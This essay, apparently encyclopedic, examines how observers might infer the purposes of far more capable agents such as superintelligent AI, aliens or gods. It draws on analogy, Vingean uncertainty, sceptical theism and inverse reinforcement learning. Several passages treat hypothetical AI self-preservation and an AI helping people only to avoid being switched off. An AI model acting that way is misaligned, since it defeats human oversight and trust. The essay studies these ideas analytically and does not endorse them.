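# Inferring the Purposes of Far More Capable Agents

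## The question and the terms it needs

Inferring the purposes of a far more capable agent means working out, from the outside, what it wants and how it would treat weaker beings. The agent may be a god, an alien civilisation or an advanced artificial intelligence (AI). *What might superintelligences value?*, a philosophy post on the Oxford University Press blog, asks whether such beings would "treasure, tolerate, ignore, or eradicate us". The question is old in Western thought, and the prospect of advanced AI has revived it.

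Grace (2023), writing on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, describes a common exchange about AI. One person suggests that an advanced AI might trade with humans instead of killing them, and another answers, "We don't trade with ants". Neither mentions what the AI wants. The first remark is true if the AI wants something humans can supply, if trading is a better way for the AI to get it than seizing or making it, and if the two sides can strike a bargain and keep it. The second is true of humans and ants, but it bears on AI only if whatever stops humans from trading with ants would also stop an AI from trading with humans. Grace thinks it would not, because the obstacle with ants is that humans can't talk to them.

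### Ability, goals and conduct

Arguments about far more capable agents often fail to distinguish what an agent can do, what it wants and what it would do. A more capable agent is one that can reliably get its way whenever its aims conflict with a weaker party's, whatever those aims are. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, argue that any aliens who made contact would probably be more capable than humans in this sense. Humans have had radio for only about a century, so another civilisation has probably had advanced technology for much longer, and one that can travel between the stars can already do something humans cannot. The paper concludes that contact would go as the aliens wished, which leaves open what the aliens would wish for.

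In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Suppose this AI could kill everyone on Earth but had no desire to do so for its own sake. Whether it would kill them anyway depends on its circumstances, such as whether bathers keep disturbing the sand, how easily it could fence off the beach, and whether somebody is likely to switch it off.

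Counting the sand is this AI's final goal, something it wants as an end in itself. Fencing off the beach would be an instrumental goal, something it wants because doing it helps achieve a final goal. Humans have instrumental goals too. Bostrom mentions tax returns, which people feel no drive to fill in but complete to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want.

The sand-counter is also indifferent to humans, meaning that it gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to them. Most drivers are indifferent in this sense to the insects that hit the windscreen. Indifference is not hatred, though the results may be much the same for the weaker party. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the idea of a vengeful AI and predicts an indifferent one,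 more likely to kill people as a side effect of pursuing its goals or as a step towards them.

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was not a superintelligence because it could only play chess. The term also differs from "more capable agent". A superintelligence with no means of acting on the world would not reliably achieve its goals. An alien fleet might reliably achieve its goals even if its crew were no smarter than humans.

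### How the strong might treat the weak

A more capable agent could treat the weaker party in at least five ways. The examples in this table come from the alien contact scenarios that Baum and colleagues collected.

| Treatment | What the weaker party is to the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material or obstacle | Matter to use up or clear away | Aliens eat humans, or destroy them to make better use of Earth's resources |
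| Instrument | A source of labour or other services | Aliens enslave humans |
| Amusement | Something to watch, keep or play with | Aliens pass through the Solar System as tourists |
| Neglect | Nothing that affects its plans | Aliens pick up human broadcasts and never reply |
| Care | A being whose good matters for its own sake | Aliens send advice on how to avoid a catastrophe |

Baum and colleagues group their scenarios differently, by whether humans end up better off, worse off or about the same. That suits their purpose, but the grouping is a poor guide to motive, because aliens who bring a disease by accident and aliens who attack on purpose both count as harmful.

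The treatments can overlap, and knowing which one applies is not enough to predict whether the weaker party survives. Neglect can be deadly, since the accidents on the same list include invasive species, self-replicating probes and physics experiments. Even an agent that gives humans full moral weight might destroy them. Baum and colleagues describe "universalist" aliens, who value certain things equally whichever civilisation has them, and who might destroy humanity if its resources would produce more of those things elsewhere. A civilisation may also be divided, as humanity is, with one faction offering help while another prepares an attack.

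### Where an observer starts

A prior over goals is the set of probabilities an observer gives to an agent's possible final goals before seeing any evidence. For example, someone might expect an unknown alien to want food and safe offspring, and give almost no chance to it wanting to count sand. Bostrom considers that prior reasonable for an alien, which presumably evolved. An artificial mind need not care about food or offspring.

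In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney models complete ignorance of an agent's goals mathematically. He represents the agent's final goals by a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1. The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The observer doesn't know the function, so treats it as a random draw. Tarsney requires the draw to be symmetric, meaning that any assignment of numbers to outcomes is as likely as the same numbers shuffled among the outcomes. The draw must also give every region of possible utility functions a nonzero probability.

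An observer might list three outcomes: humans flourish, humans survive unnoticed, and humans die out. Under a symmetric prior, an agent that values these at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 is as likely as one that values them at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Ties aside, each outcome has a one in three chance of being the agent's favourite. But this result depends on how the observer draws up the list. If the observer splits extinction into a quick version and a slow one, there are four outcomes, and the chance that the agent's favourite involves extinction rises from a third to a half, even though the observer has learned nothing. A prior that is neutral in every respect is therefore hard to find, and anyone who argues from total ignorance has already chosen how to divide up the possibilities.

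Knowing where the agent came from helps more. Bostrom gives two examples for AI. If its designers can reliably install a goal, one can predict that the AI will pursue it. If the AI began as a detailed copy of a human brain, it may keep some of that person's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Observers will usually know much less about the origins of an alien civilisation or a god.

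### Four routes of inference

From this starting point, people try to reach conclusions about the agent using its behaviour, its intelligence, reasons that hold for most goals, and analogy.

Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour requires a situation in which agents with different goals would act differently. It also requires some assurance that the agent is not choosing its behaviour to influence what the observer concludes. An AI that helps people because it cares about them will look the same as one that helps because helping keeps it switched on, for as long as helping has that effect. This is a case of underdetermination, in which the same evidence fits several incompatible accounts of an agent's goals or beliefs.

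Some people argue instead that a sufficiently great mind would have seen that cruelty is wrong, or would have outgrown it. Their argument holds only if intelligence influences what a mind wants. The orthogonality thesis is the contrary claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The argument also requires that the goals great minds would share be good for the weak. As the Oxford University Press post points out, superintelligences might all come to revere a God to whom humans are irrelevant.

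An observer who knows almost nothing about an agent's final goals may still be able to predict some of its instrumental goals. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Predicting an agent's behaviour from this claim requires assuming that the agent plans competently and that its final goal is probably one that survival and resources would serve. Bostrom argues that this method becomes more useful as the agent becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would advance its goals. The method predicts only the agent's means, so predicting what would happen to humans also requires knowing whether they hold something the agent needs or stand in its way.

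The remark about ants is an argument from analogy, and arguments of that kind need a closer look.

### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy reasons from a known case, the source case, to an unknown one, the target case. In the basic form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the two cases share some features, the source case has a further feature, and we conclude that the target case has that feature too, or a similar one. In the ant argument, the source case is humans dealing with ants and the target case is an AI dealing with humans. The shared feature is an enormous gap in power, and the further feature is the absence of trade.

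*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are similar. An AI is physically at least as different from a person as a person is from an ant, but this doesn't weaken the ant argument if power and trade are related in the same way in both cases.

The basic form gives no reason to think that the shared features cause the outcome. Two arguments discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show why such a reason matters. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The same thing happens on Earth when the sun strikes mountains, so he inferred that the moon has mountains. The inference was good because light and shadow behave the same way in both places. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other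 planets may have inhabitants, since they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid listed several similarities but did not explain how they would produce life.

Logicians have disagreed about how bad Reid's argument is. Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because its conclusion was so modest. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew too little about the properties that might matter. The dispute is relevant to more capable agents because we know no more about them. An analogy with human conquest might give us reason to take conquest by an AI seriously, yet fall well short of making it probable.

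The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two tests. The source case must contain a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, and no critical difference may prevent that connection from holding in the target case. Grace objects that the ant argument fails the first test, because the gap in power is not what prevents trade with ants.

An argument from analogy fails the first test when the things it compares share only irrelevant features. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so. Extra similarities can also mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion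 years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. Yet it was probably a better place for life then, because cold makes life less likely.

The other common mistake is to choose a source case because of how it ended. People who expect the worst bring up ants, while more hopeful people bring up dogs. Humans are far more capable than either animal but treat them very differently, so the gap in capability alone cannot explain the difference. Baum and colleagues find that authors writing about aliens similarly often assume a scenario that reflects their own hopes and fears. According to textbooks, several analogies with the same conclusion make a stronger argument than one, but this holds only if nobody has left out contrary analogies. It would be fairer to fix a rule for choosing cases before looking at the outcomes, such as including every species that humans regularly deal with,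 and then to ask what distinguishes the species that fared well from those that fared badly.

Even a fair selection of cases is hard to generalize from, because the stronger party is human in most of the examples people use. An outcome that depended on pity or a taste for meat carries over only to an agent with a similar motive.

Assuming such motives without argument is anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting humanlike traits in nonhuman things. Bostrom borrows an example from a draft chapter on AI risk by Yudkowsky (2006), which describes old science-fiction magazine covers showing a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect with its own evolutionary history would have no evident reason to desire her. Yudkowsky suggests that the artist never considered the insect's mind and treated attractiveness as a property of the woman. The artist might reply that advanced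 aliens would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it, but an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. People think this way even when it conflicts with their stated beliefs. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) asked university students about God, and nearly all agreed that God can do several mental tasks at once. They also tested the students' memory of short stories, using statements that gave God human limits, such as finishing one prayer before answering the next. The students "remembered" these statements 61 per cent of the time, though none had been in the stories, while getting 86 per cent of the plain facts right. With a fictional supercomputer in God's place, the error rate on such statements was about half. The groups were small, and the statements concerned attention, senses and location, so the experiment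 is only indirect evidence about how people imagine such a being's motives.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* warns of the opposite error, "mechanomorphism", which is expecting an AI to behave like a stereotypical machine. An AI that was good enough at predicting the world would know exactly what people had meant by their orders, but might not care. One version of the error is to expect that it would carry out the orders blindly and wipe out humanity without ever realising that people had wanted something else. Kasparov made a related mistake about ability in 1989, eight years before he lost to Deep Blue, when he called the idea of a computer becoming world champion ridiculous, arguing that a machine would always remain a machine.

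## Acts and reasons that a weaker mind cannot foresee

A novice who plays chess against a grandmaster cannot tell what the grandmaster will do next, but has very little doubt about who will win. The amount of doubt depends on the gap between their ratings, which measure players' strength from their past results. FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, publishes a table that converts this gap into an expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who is 200 points ahead can expect to score 0.76, one 400 points ahead 0.92, and one 700 points ahead 0.99. An expected score differs from a probability of winning because it includes draws, so 76 points from a hundred games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Even a player who leads by 500 or 600 points would probably concede at least one draw in ten or twenty games, according to ChessBase's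 *The Elo rating system*.

The novice can predict the grandmaster's moves far less well than the grandmaster's score. Suppose the rating gap is 700 points and the novice guesses each move correctly half the time, which is generous. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting forty moves in a row right is 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion. Yet the novice can confidently put the grandmaster's expected score at 0.99.

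### Predicting the result without the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this difficulty when he wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He tried a similar story, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that once minds greater than ours exist, extrapolation will fail and we will no longer understand the world.

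*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, quotes Vinge's story but rejects the idea that we can know nothing about smarter minds. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. To build a machine that played better than they did, its programmers therefore had to give up being able to predict its every move, but they still knew that it would try to win.

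To show how this differs from ordinary ignorance, Arbital describes an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. You would then have the same expectations about either player's next move, but very different expectations about the game. A surprising move from Deep Blue is a bad sign for you, because it probably found something you missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

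In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, and this would be just as true if the friend lived in another part of the city. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the roads and plans well enough to get him there. A kidnapper who knew the roads as well would make equally unpredictable turns but take him somewhere else.

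So the method needs a known goal, and with a god or an alien civilisation the goal is usually what we are trying to find out. It also needs evidence of ability. FIDE publishes a new player's rating only after at least five games against rated opponents, and nobody has comparable results for a mind that no one has met. In very simple settings, though, we can predict the moves as well. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses could do no better than a careful child, because the child knows how never to lose.

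### A proof that prediction must fail

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn the intuition behind these examples into an impossibility result. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the particular actions of a system smarter than they are, even when they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
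2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as a superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The argument shows only that no person can predict all of the decisions. A student may be able to predict a professor's answers to most questions, including every easy one, without being as clever as the professor. The proof implies that each person will fail to predict at least one decision, but it does not show how many they would miss or whether those would be the ones that mattered to them. People might be unable to foresee the design a superintelligence would choose for a power station, yet still foresee what it would do to the village on the site.

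The step from predicting an agent's moves to being as smart as the agent is also open to question. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all its computations on paper. This person would get every move right without understanding chess. Nobody would live long enough to finish, but that limit comes from time and memory, not from the definition of "smarter". The proof therefore needs a further premise about how much calculation the predictor can do.

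Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can be better than chance, and he quotes writers who think we can forecast a good deal. Bostrom, replying to Vinge, expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested that if the people who build the first superintelligence can pass their values on to it, we might be able to predict from those values what it will do with the space it occupies. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Physical limits apply to any agent, but they rule out very little that a powerful agent might want to do to a weak one.

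Yampolskiy proposes, as a rough guide, that an observer's surprise should grow in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the observer and the agent. That may be reasonable for individual actions, but the chess table shows the opposite for results. A game between equals is the hardest to predict, and the result becomes more certain as the gap between the players widens.

### Options for which we have no concepts

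Chess is an easier case in one respect, because the rules list everything a player can do. The novice may not see why a move is good but can recognise it as a move. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that the novice also knows the program will not knock over the board. There is no such list outside a game. People in the tenth century could not have planned against people in the twentieth, even though they were biologically the same.

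In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that humans could not have imagined and that human concepts barely fit. He cannot give an example, since any option he could describe would be one a human had thought of. So he puts humans in the AI's position and imagines that ants have somehow managed to align them with the ants' interests. The humans do what the ants would want, as the ants themselves understand it. He tells the story through a series of short memoirs by these humans.

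In his opening memoir, the humans build bridges for their ant colonies and spear any anteater that comes near. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans don't know what to do, or even whether dealing with it is their responsibility. Nobody told them to study disease, because ants have no concept of it.

The humans in the next memoir have more freedom, and they find killing anteaters deeply satisfying, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They release each anteater beside an ant colony and spear it there, because that is the most satisfying way to kill it. Sometimes the anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans, but on average this arrangement satisfies them more than any other. Conitzer says that if the ants understood this, they would rather have had no humans at all. But they could not have foreseen it, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards,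 because they cannot grasp what an anteater farm is.

A later memoir describes a more conscientious arrangement, in which a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides they would want to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop at an accelerated pace. An engineer who builds the spaceships says the Council has given up asking the ants directly. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

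Conitzer asks whether we could sensibly instruct such a mind. He assumes for the sake of argument that it would follow the instructions, so his memoirs are not evidence about what a superior mind would want if left to itself. They do weaken predictions that start from a known goal. An ant that knew the humans loved killing anteaters would have expected to be safe. Unlike a win in chess, which everyone can describe in advance, what the humans would count as success was something the ants had no description of.

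The memoirs also add to the difficulty with neutral priors, which depend on how the observer lists the possible outcomes. An ant's list would not include the farms under any description. Humans are somewhat better placed, because we can reserve some probability for outcomes we have not thought of, and we can often describe what an option would do to us without understanding the option itself. A slightly more intelligent ant could think "many of us will be eaten" without any idea of farming. Missing concepts therefore matter less for the question of whether the weaker party lives or dies than they do in the case of the spaceships, where it is hard to say whether the ants have been helped or harmed.

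How far this applies to us depends on whether the gap between humans and a superior mind would resemble the gap between ants and humans. Conitzer considers the view that it would not, because humans have language and culture and could, with enough time and help, learn to follow whatever a superintelligence understood. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already close to a maximum, but sees no grounds for confidence in it. He notes that people struggle to understand quantum physics intuitively even a century after its discovery. This example could support either side, since physicists who lack the intuition can still calculate what will happen.

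### Seeing no reason for an act

If a superior mind might have options we cannot conceive of, it might also have reasons we cannot conceive of. Suppose such a mind does something that looks cruel, and after long thought we find no good reason for it. Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about whether we may then conclude that no good reason exists.

The dispute arises from the problem of evil. In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. He argued that an all-powerful and perfectly good God would allow this only if doing so were necessary for some greater good or to prevent something worse. Nobody can think of a good that would require it. Rowe concluded that there probably isn't one, and so that there is probably no such God. Inferring that there is no reason because we can't see one is called a "noseeum inference", after a biting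 insect that is usually too small to see.

Sceptical theists reject the inference because they hold that even if God exists, humans should not expect to understand God's plans. Our failure to see a reason is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Stephen Wykstra, who started the modern debate in 1984, defended this view with a general condition on inferences. Roughly, you may infer a claim from how things look only if it is reasonable to believe that they would probably look different if the claim were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* illustrates the condition with a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, inspects it by eye and declares it free of germs. This conclusion is unjustified because a contaminated needle would look the same.

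Wykstra argued that we are in the doctor's position with respect to God's reasons. He compared the gap between God's wisdom and ours to the gap between an adult's and a one-month-old infant's. A baby having an injection has no idea what good it serves, and would be wrong to conclude that it serves none. Other sceptical theists use the example of a chess novice who cannot see how a grandmaster's move helps. Unlike the baby, the novice knows that the aim is to win.

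Critics objected that Wykstra's condition would forbid much ordinary reasoning. If a child has slept at nap time every day for three months, a parent can reasonably infer that the child is asleep at nap time today. The condition would forbid this inference, because the record of the past three months would be the same even if the child were awake today. Wykstra and Timothy Perrine therefore restated the condition to require that the evidence have less than a 50 per cent chance of occurring if the belief is false.

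Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks it equally likely that a good reason exists and that none does. If there is none, the observer will certainly see none. If there is one, an observer with the understanding of an infant might still miss it nine times in ten. Seeing no reason then fails the revised condition and lowers the probability of a good reason only from 50 per cent to about 47. An observer who would miss a real reason just two times in ten should lower it to about 17 per cent. Wykstra is therefore right that a sufficiently limited observer learns almost nothing from seeing no reason, but seeing none never makes a good reason more likely, however limited the observer is.

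Rowe replied that parents may let a child go through a painful operation for reasons the child can't understand, but loving parents stay and comfort the child while it happens. Many people suffer without any sense that God is present, and Rowe thought this was not what we should expect if God loves us as a parent would. The philosopher Michael Bergmann answers that God's silence might serve some good unknown to us. That answer is consistent, but it makes the comparison with parents much less useful. A child trusts its parents partly because it could feel them holding it long before it understood anything about medicine. If silence is as compatible with love as comfort is, the comparison no longer gives us that reason for trust.

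The more serious objection is that sceptical theism also removes grounds for trusting God. Suppose God were deceiving us into thinking that the Earth is very old. We can see no good reason for such a deception, but a sceptical theist holds that this does not show there is none. Jonback quotes a similar point from the philosopher Ian Wilks, that for all a sceptical theist knows, God made the sun orbit the Earth and had an unknown reason for supplying so much astronomical evidence to the contrary.

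Bergmann and others reply that we can know things about the physical world without first proving that God isn't deceiving us. This reply is weaker for things that people could learn only from God. Many religions promise an eternal afterlife, for example, and believers have no independent way to check that promise. Anyone who excuses a superior being's harsh acts by citing reasons beyond our understanding must accept that it might have similar reasons for making promises it will not keep.

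Both comparisons also assume that we know the stronger party's motives. The baby's parents love it, and the grandmaster wants to win. If we already know that an agent is benevolent, we can reasonably suppose that its puzzling acts have benevolent reasons. But if we are trying to find out whether it is benevolent, hidden bad reasons for acts that look kind are as possible as hidden good reasons for acts that look cruel.

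### Four hypotheses about the first causes

We can compare accounts of a superior being's character without looking for its reasons. In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Philo considers four hypotheses about the first causes of the universe: that they are perfectly good, perfectly malicious, divided between goodness and malice, or neither good nor malicious. He thinks the world's mixture of happiness and misery can never prove perfect goodness or perfect malice. The steady operation of natural laws seems to him to be evidence against a division between good and bad causes. That leaves indifferent causes, which have "no more regard to good above ill, than to heat above cold".

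Morriston (2014), in *Skeptical Demonism*, doubts that Hume fully endorsed this, because elsewhere in the *Dialogues* Philo says that experience supports no definite conclusion about the character of the first causes. Morriston suggests that Hume may have meant only that indifference is the least unlikely of the four hypotheses.

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Draper turned Philo's remarks into a more exact argument. He compared theism with a "hypothesis of indifference", which is roughly that life on Earth does not result from the actions of either a benevolent or a malevolent creator. This covers both a universe with no creator and one whose creator does not care. Draper asked how well each hypothesis predicts the pattern of pleasure and pain we find. Biology leads us to expect pleasure to reinforce behaviour that helps an organism survive and reproduce, and pain to deter behaviour that doesn't.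 The hypothesis of indifference gives us no reason to expect anything else, but theism does, because a good God would presumably also use pleasure and pain for moral or religious purposes, for example by making the virtuous happier than the vicious. Since the biological predictions are accurate, Draper concluded that the evidence fits indifference much better.

The reasoning uses a standard rule of probability. Let I be indifference, T theism and E the observed pattern of pleasure and pain. Then:

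P(I | E) / P(T | E) = [P(E | I) / P(E | T)] × [P(I) / P(T)]

The left-hand side is the ratio of the probability of indifference to that of theism, given the evidence. The first factor on the right is the ratio of the evidence's probability under indifference to its probability under theism, and the second is the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities before considering the evidence. If E is ten times as likely under indifference, and the hypotheses started out equally probable, indifference ends up ten times as probable as theism. If theism started out twenty times as probable, it still ends up twice as probable as indifference.

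Critics can therefore dispute the starting probabilities. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that theism may have enough support from elsewhere to withstand Draper's evidence, and questions whether Draper's conclusion is significant even if it is correct. According to a summary on the website Internet Infidels, Draper replies that Plantinga has not shown that the conclusion leaves most theists' belief rational, and that the conclusion could be significant even if their belief remained rational.

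Other critics attack the comparison of likelihoods. Howard-Snyder (1994), in *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain*, examines each of Draper's arguments for it and finds that none succeeds. Peter van Inwagen suggests that, for all we know, any world with higher forms of life must either have roughly our distribution of pleasure and pain or be massively irregular. If theism made that suggestion very probable, theism would predict the evidence about as well as the hypothesis of indifference does. Perrine argues that sceptical claims about our knowledge of value are also probable given theism, and that once we add those claims we can no longer say what theism predicts.

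Draper's argument from pleasure and pain concerns whether certain evils were to be expected, so it does not rely on a noseeum inference. In *Confirmation theory and the core of CORNEA*, he grants that if we shouldn't expect to know God's reasons, our failure to explain those evils is not strong evidence against God. A critic who says that God may have had reasons for them needs to show that such reasons were likely. Otherwise the critic has only made theism compatible with the evidence, and almost any hypothesis can be made compatible with almost any evidence by adding enough to it.

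Morriston tests the sceptical reply by imagining "demonists", who believe that a supremely powerful and perfectly malicious being rules the world. A visitor who knew only this about the ruler would be astonished to find sunsets, babies' smiles and Mozart. Demonists could reply that the Demon permits these things to bring about greater evils, and that creatures like us should not expect to understand how. Nobody finds this convincing. A visitor who expected a perfectly good ruler would be similarly surprised by the world's misery. Sceptical theists offer much the same reply, and Morriston thinks it fails in both cases.

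Stephen Law popularized a similar argument, the evil-god challenge, which asks theists to explain why belief in a good god is significantly more reasonable than belief in an evil one. They might answer that there is independent evidence of God's goodness. But they cannot easily cite the world's beauty as evidence if they also hold that we have no idea what kind of world a good God would make.

Morriston needs only the modest premise that indifference was at least as probable as theism to begin with. If the evidence favours indifference over theism, indifference ends up more probable. Since the two cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to no more than one, so the probability of theism must be below one half. The same reasoning applies to demonism. Morriston doesn't conclude that indifference is true, because he has left out creators of mixed character and perhaps other possibilities.

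Morriston's result also depends on his assumptions that the universe contains creatures that can feel pleasure and pain, and that whoever made it likes a great variety of living things. The only evidence he then considers is how well or badly the creatures' lives go. A benevolent creator would have a motive for making beings that can feel, and so would a malicious one that wanted victims. An indifferent creator, which cared nothing for creatures, would need some other motive, so Morriston gives all three a taste for variety. Without that assumption, the existence of any creatures would count against an indifferent creator. It would not count in the same way against Draper's broader hypothesis, which allows that there was no creator.

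## What observed behaviour shows about an agent's goals

Philo and Draper had only one world from which to judge its maker. Computer scientists have studied an easier version of the problem, in which an observer watches an agent make many choices and knows its options each time. Even then, the observer can never determine from behaviour alone what the agent wants.

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by scoring what it does. The scores come from a reward function, which gives a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation. The AI learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation it might meet. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a policy to a reward function that the policy maximises. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using it to help machines learn skills from experts and to find out what a natural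 system is optimising.

### Many goals fit the same acts

Ng and Russell found that many reward functions can fit the same policy, and that a reward of zero for everything fits any policy. Suppose a sea god has rescued a hundred drowning sailors. It may love sailors, or its reward may be zero for everything, in which case rescuing them was as good as any other action.

One might object that an agent with no preferences would be unlikely to do the same thing a hundred times. Some later methods account for this by assuming that an agent usually, but not always, chooses the better action. Under that assumption, an agent with zero reward would choose at random, so if it had two options each time, the chance of a hundred rescues in a row would be 0.5^100. That makes zero reward a very poor explanation, but only because the observer has assumed something about how the agent makes mistakes.

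Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The difference is like that between dollars and cents. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes a less obvious way to make equivalent reward functions. One can attach any number Φ(s) to each situation s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the agent's discount on rewards that come one step later. Over a whole course of action, the additions come to the same total whichever route the agent takes, so its choices don't change.

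The serious ambiguity is between reward functions that lead to the same acts in one environment and different acts in another. A mouse that always runs to one corner of a maze might want the cheese there or the warmth of the lamp above it, and an experimenter can find out which by moving the lamp. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will could recover the reward function in a small number of experiments, except for its scale and the possibility that it is zero everywhere. Their proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every experiment and that the experimenter has far more control over the agent's surroundings than humans would have over those of a god or an alien fleet.

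An observer who can't experiment needs a rule for choosing among the remaining reward functions, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that different algorithms use different rules. Ng and Russell preferred the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) compares the observed behaviour with a baseline policy that the observer knows or assumes is much worse. This is reasonable when teaching a robot to drive, because people already know what bad driving looks like, but nobody knows what the sea god would count as doing badly.

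### Separating aims from competence

If a chess player loses every game, the losses alone don't show whether the player is trying to win and playing badly or trying to lose and playing well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were asking how an AI could learn what humans want, but the mathematics applies to any observer and any agent.

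They divide an agent into two hidden parts. The reward function R is what the agent wants. The planner p is the process, including any biases and mistakes, that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the complete policy from the start. Unlike the chess novice, this observer can predict every move, so further observation would add no information.

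Any reward function at all can fit the policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. The usual remedy for having too many explanations is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the simplest pairs are absurd:

- The sea god wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever the reward function.
- The reward function gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so the god rescues sailors because it wants to do exactly what it does.
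- The reward function gives −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so the god is perfectly perverse and does only what it hates.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces the simplest pair that fits can run that pair's planner on its reward function to get π, and then needs only a few more instructions to build any of the three absurd pairs. Each absurd pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair, whatever that is.

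We can use the same trick to reverse a sensible pair of planner and reward function. If a god that loves sailors and plans well would follow π, so would a god that hates sailors but plans as though it loved them. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p plans for any reward function as p would for its negative. The two minus signs cancel and add very little to the length of the program, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether the god loves sailors or hates them.

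Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the pair we would consider correct for a human is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

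Because the length of a program depends on the programming language, someone could avoid this result by designing a language in which the correct pair had the shortest program, but they would already need to know the correct pair. A few extra instructions might also matter more than they appear to, because simplicity priors commonly halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit. Ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less likely. This penalty doesn't reliably help with the perverse god, since a program that looks for the lowest score need not be longer than one that looks for the highest.

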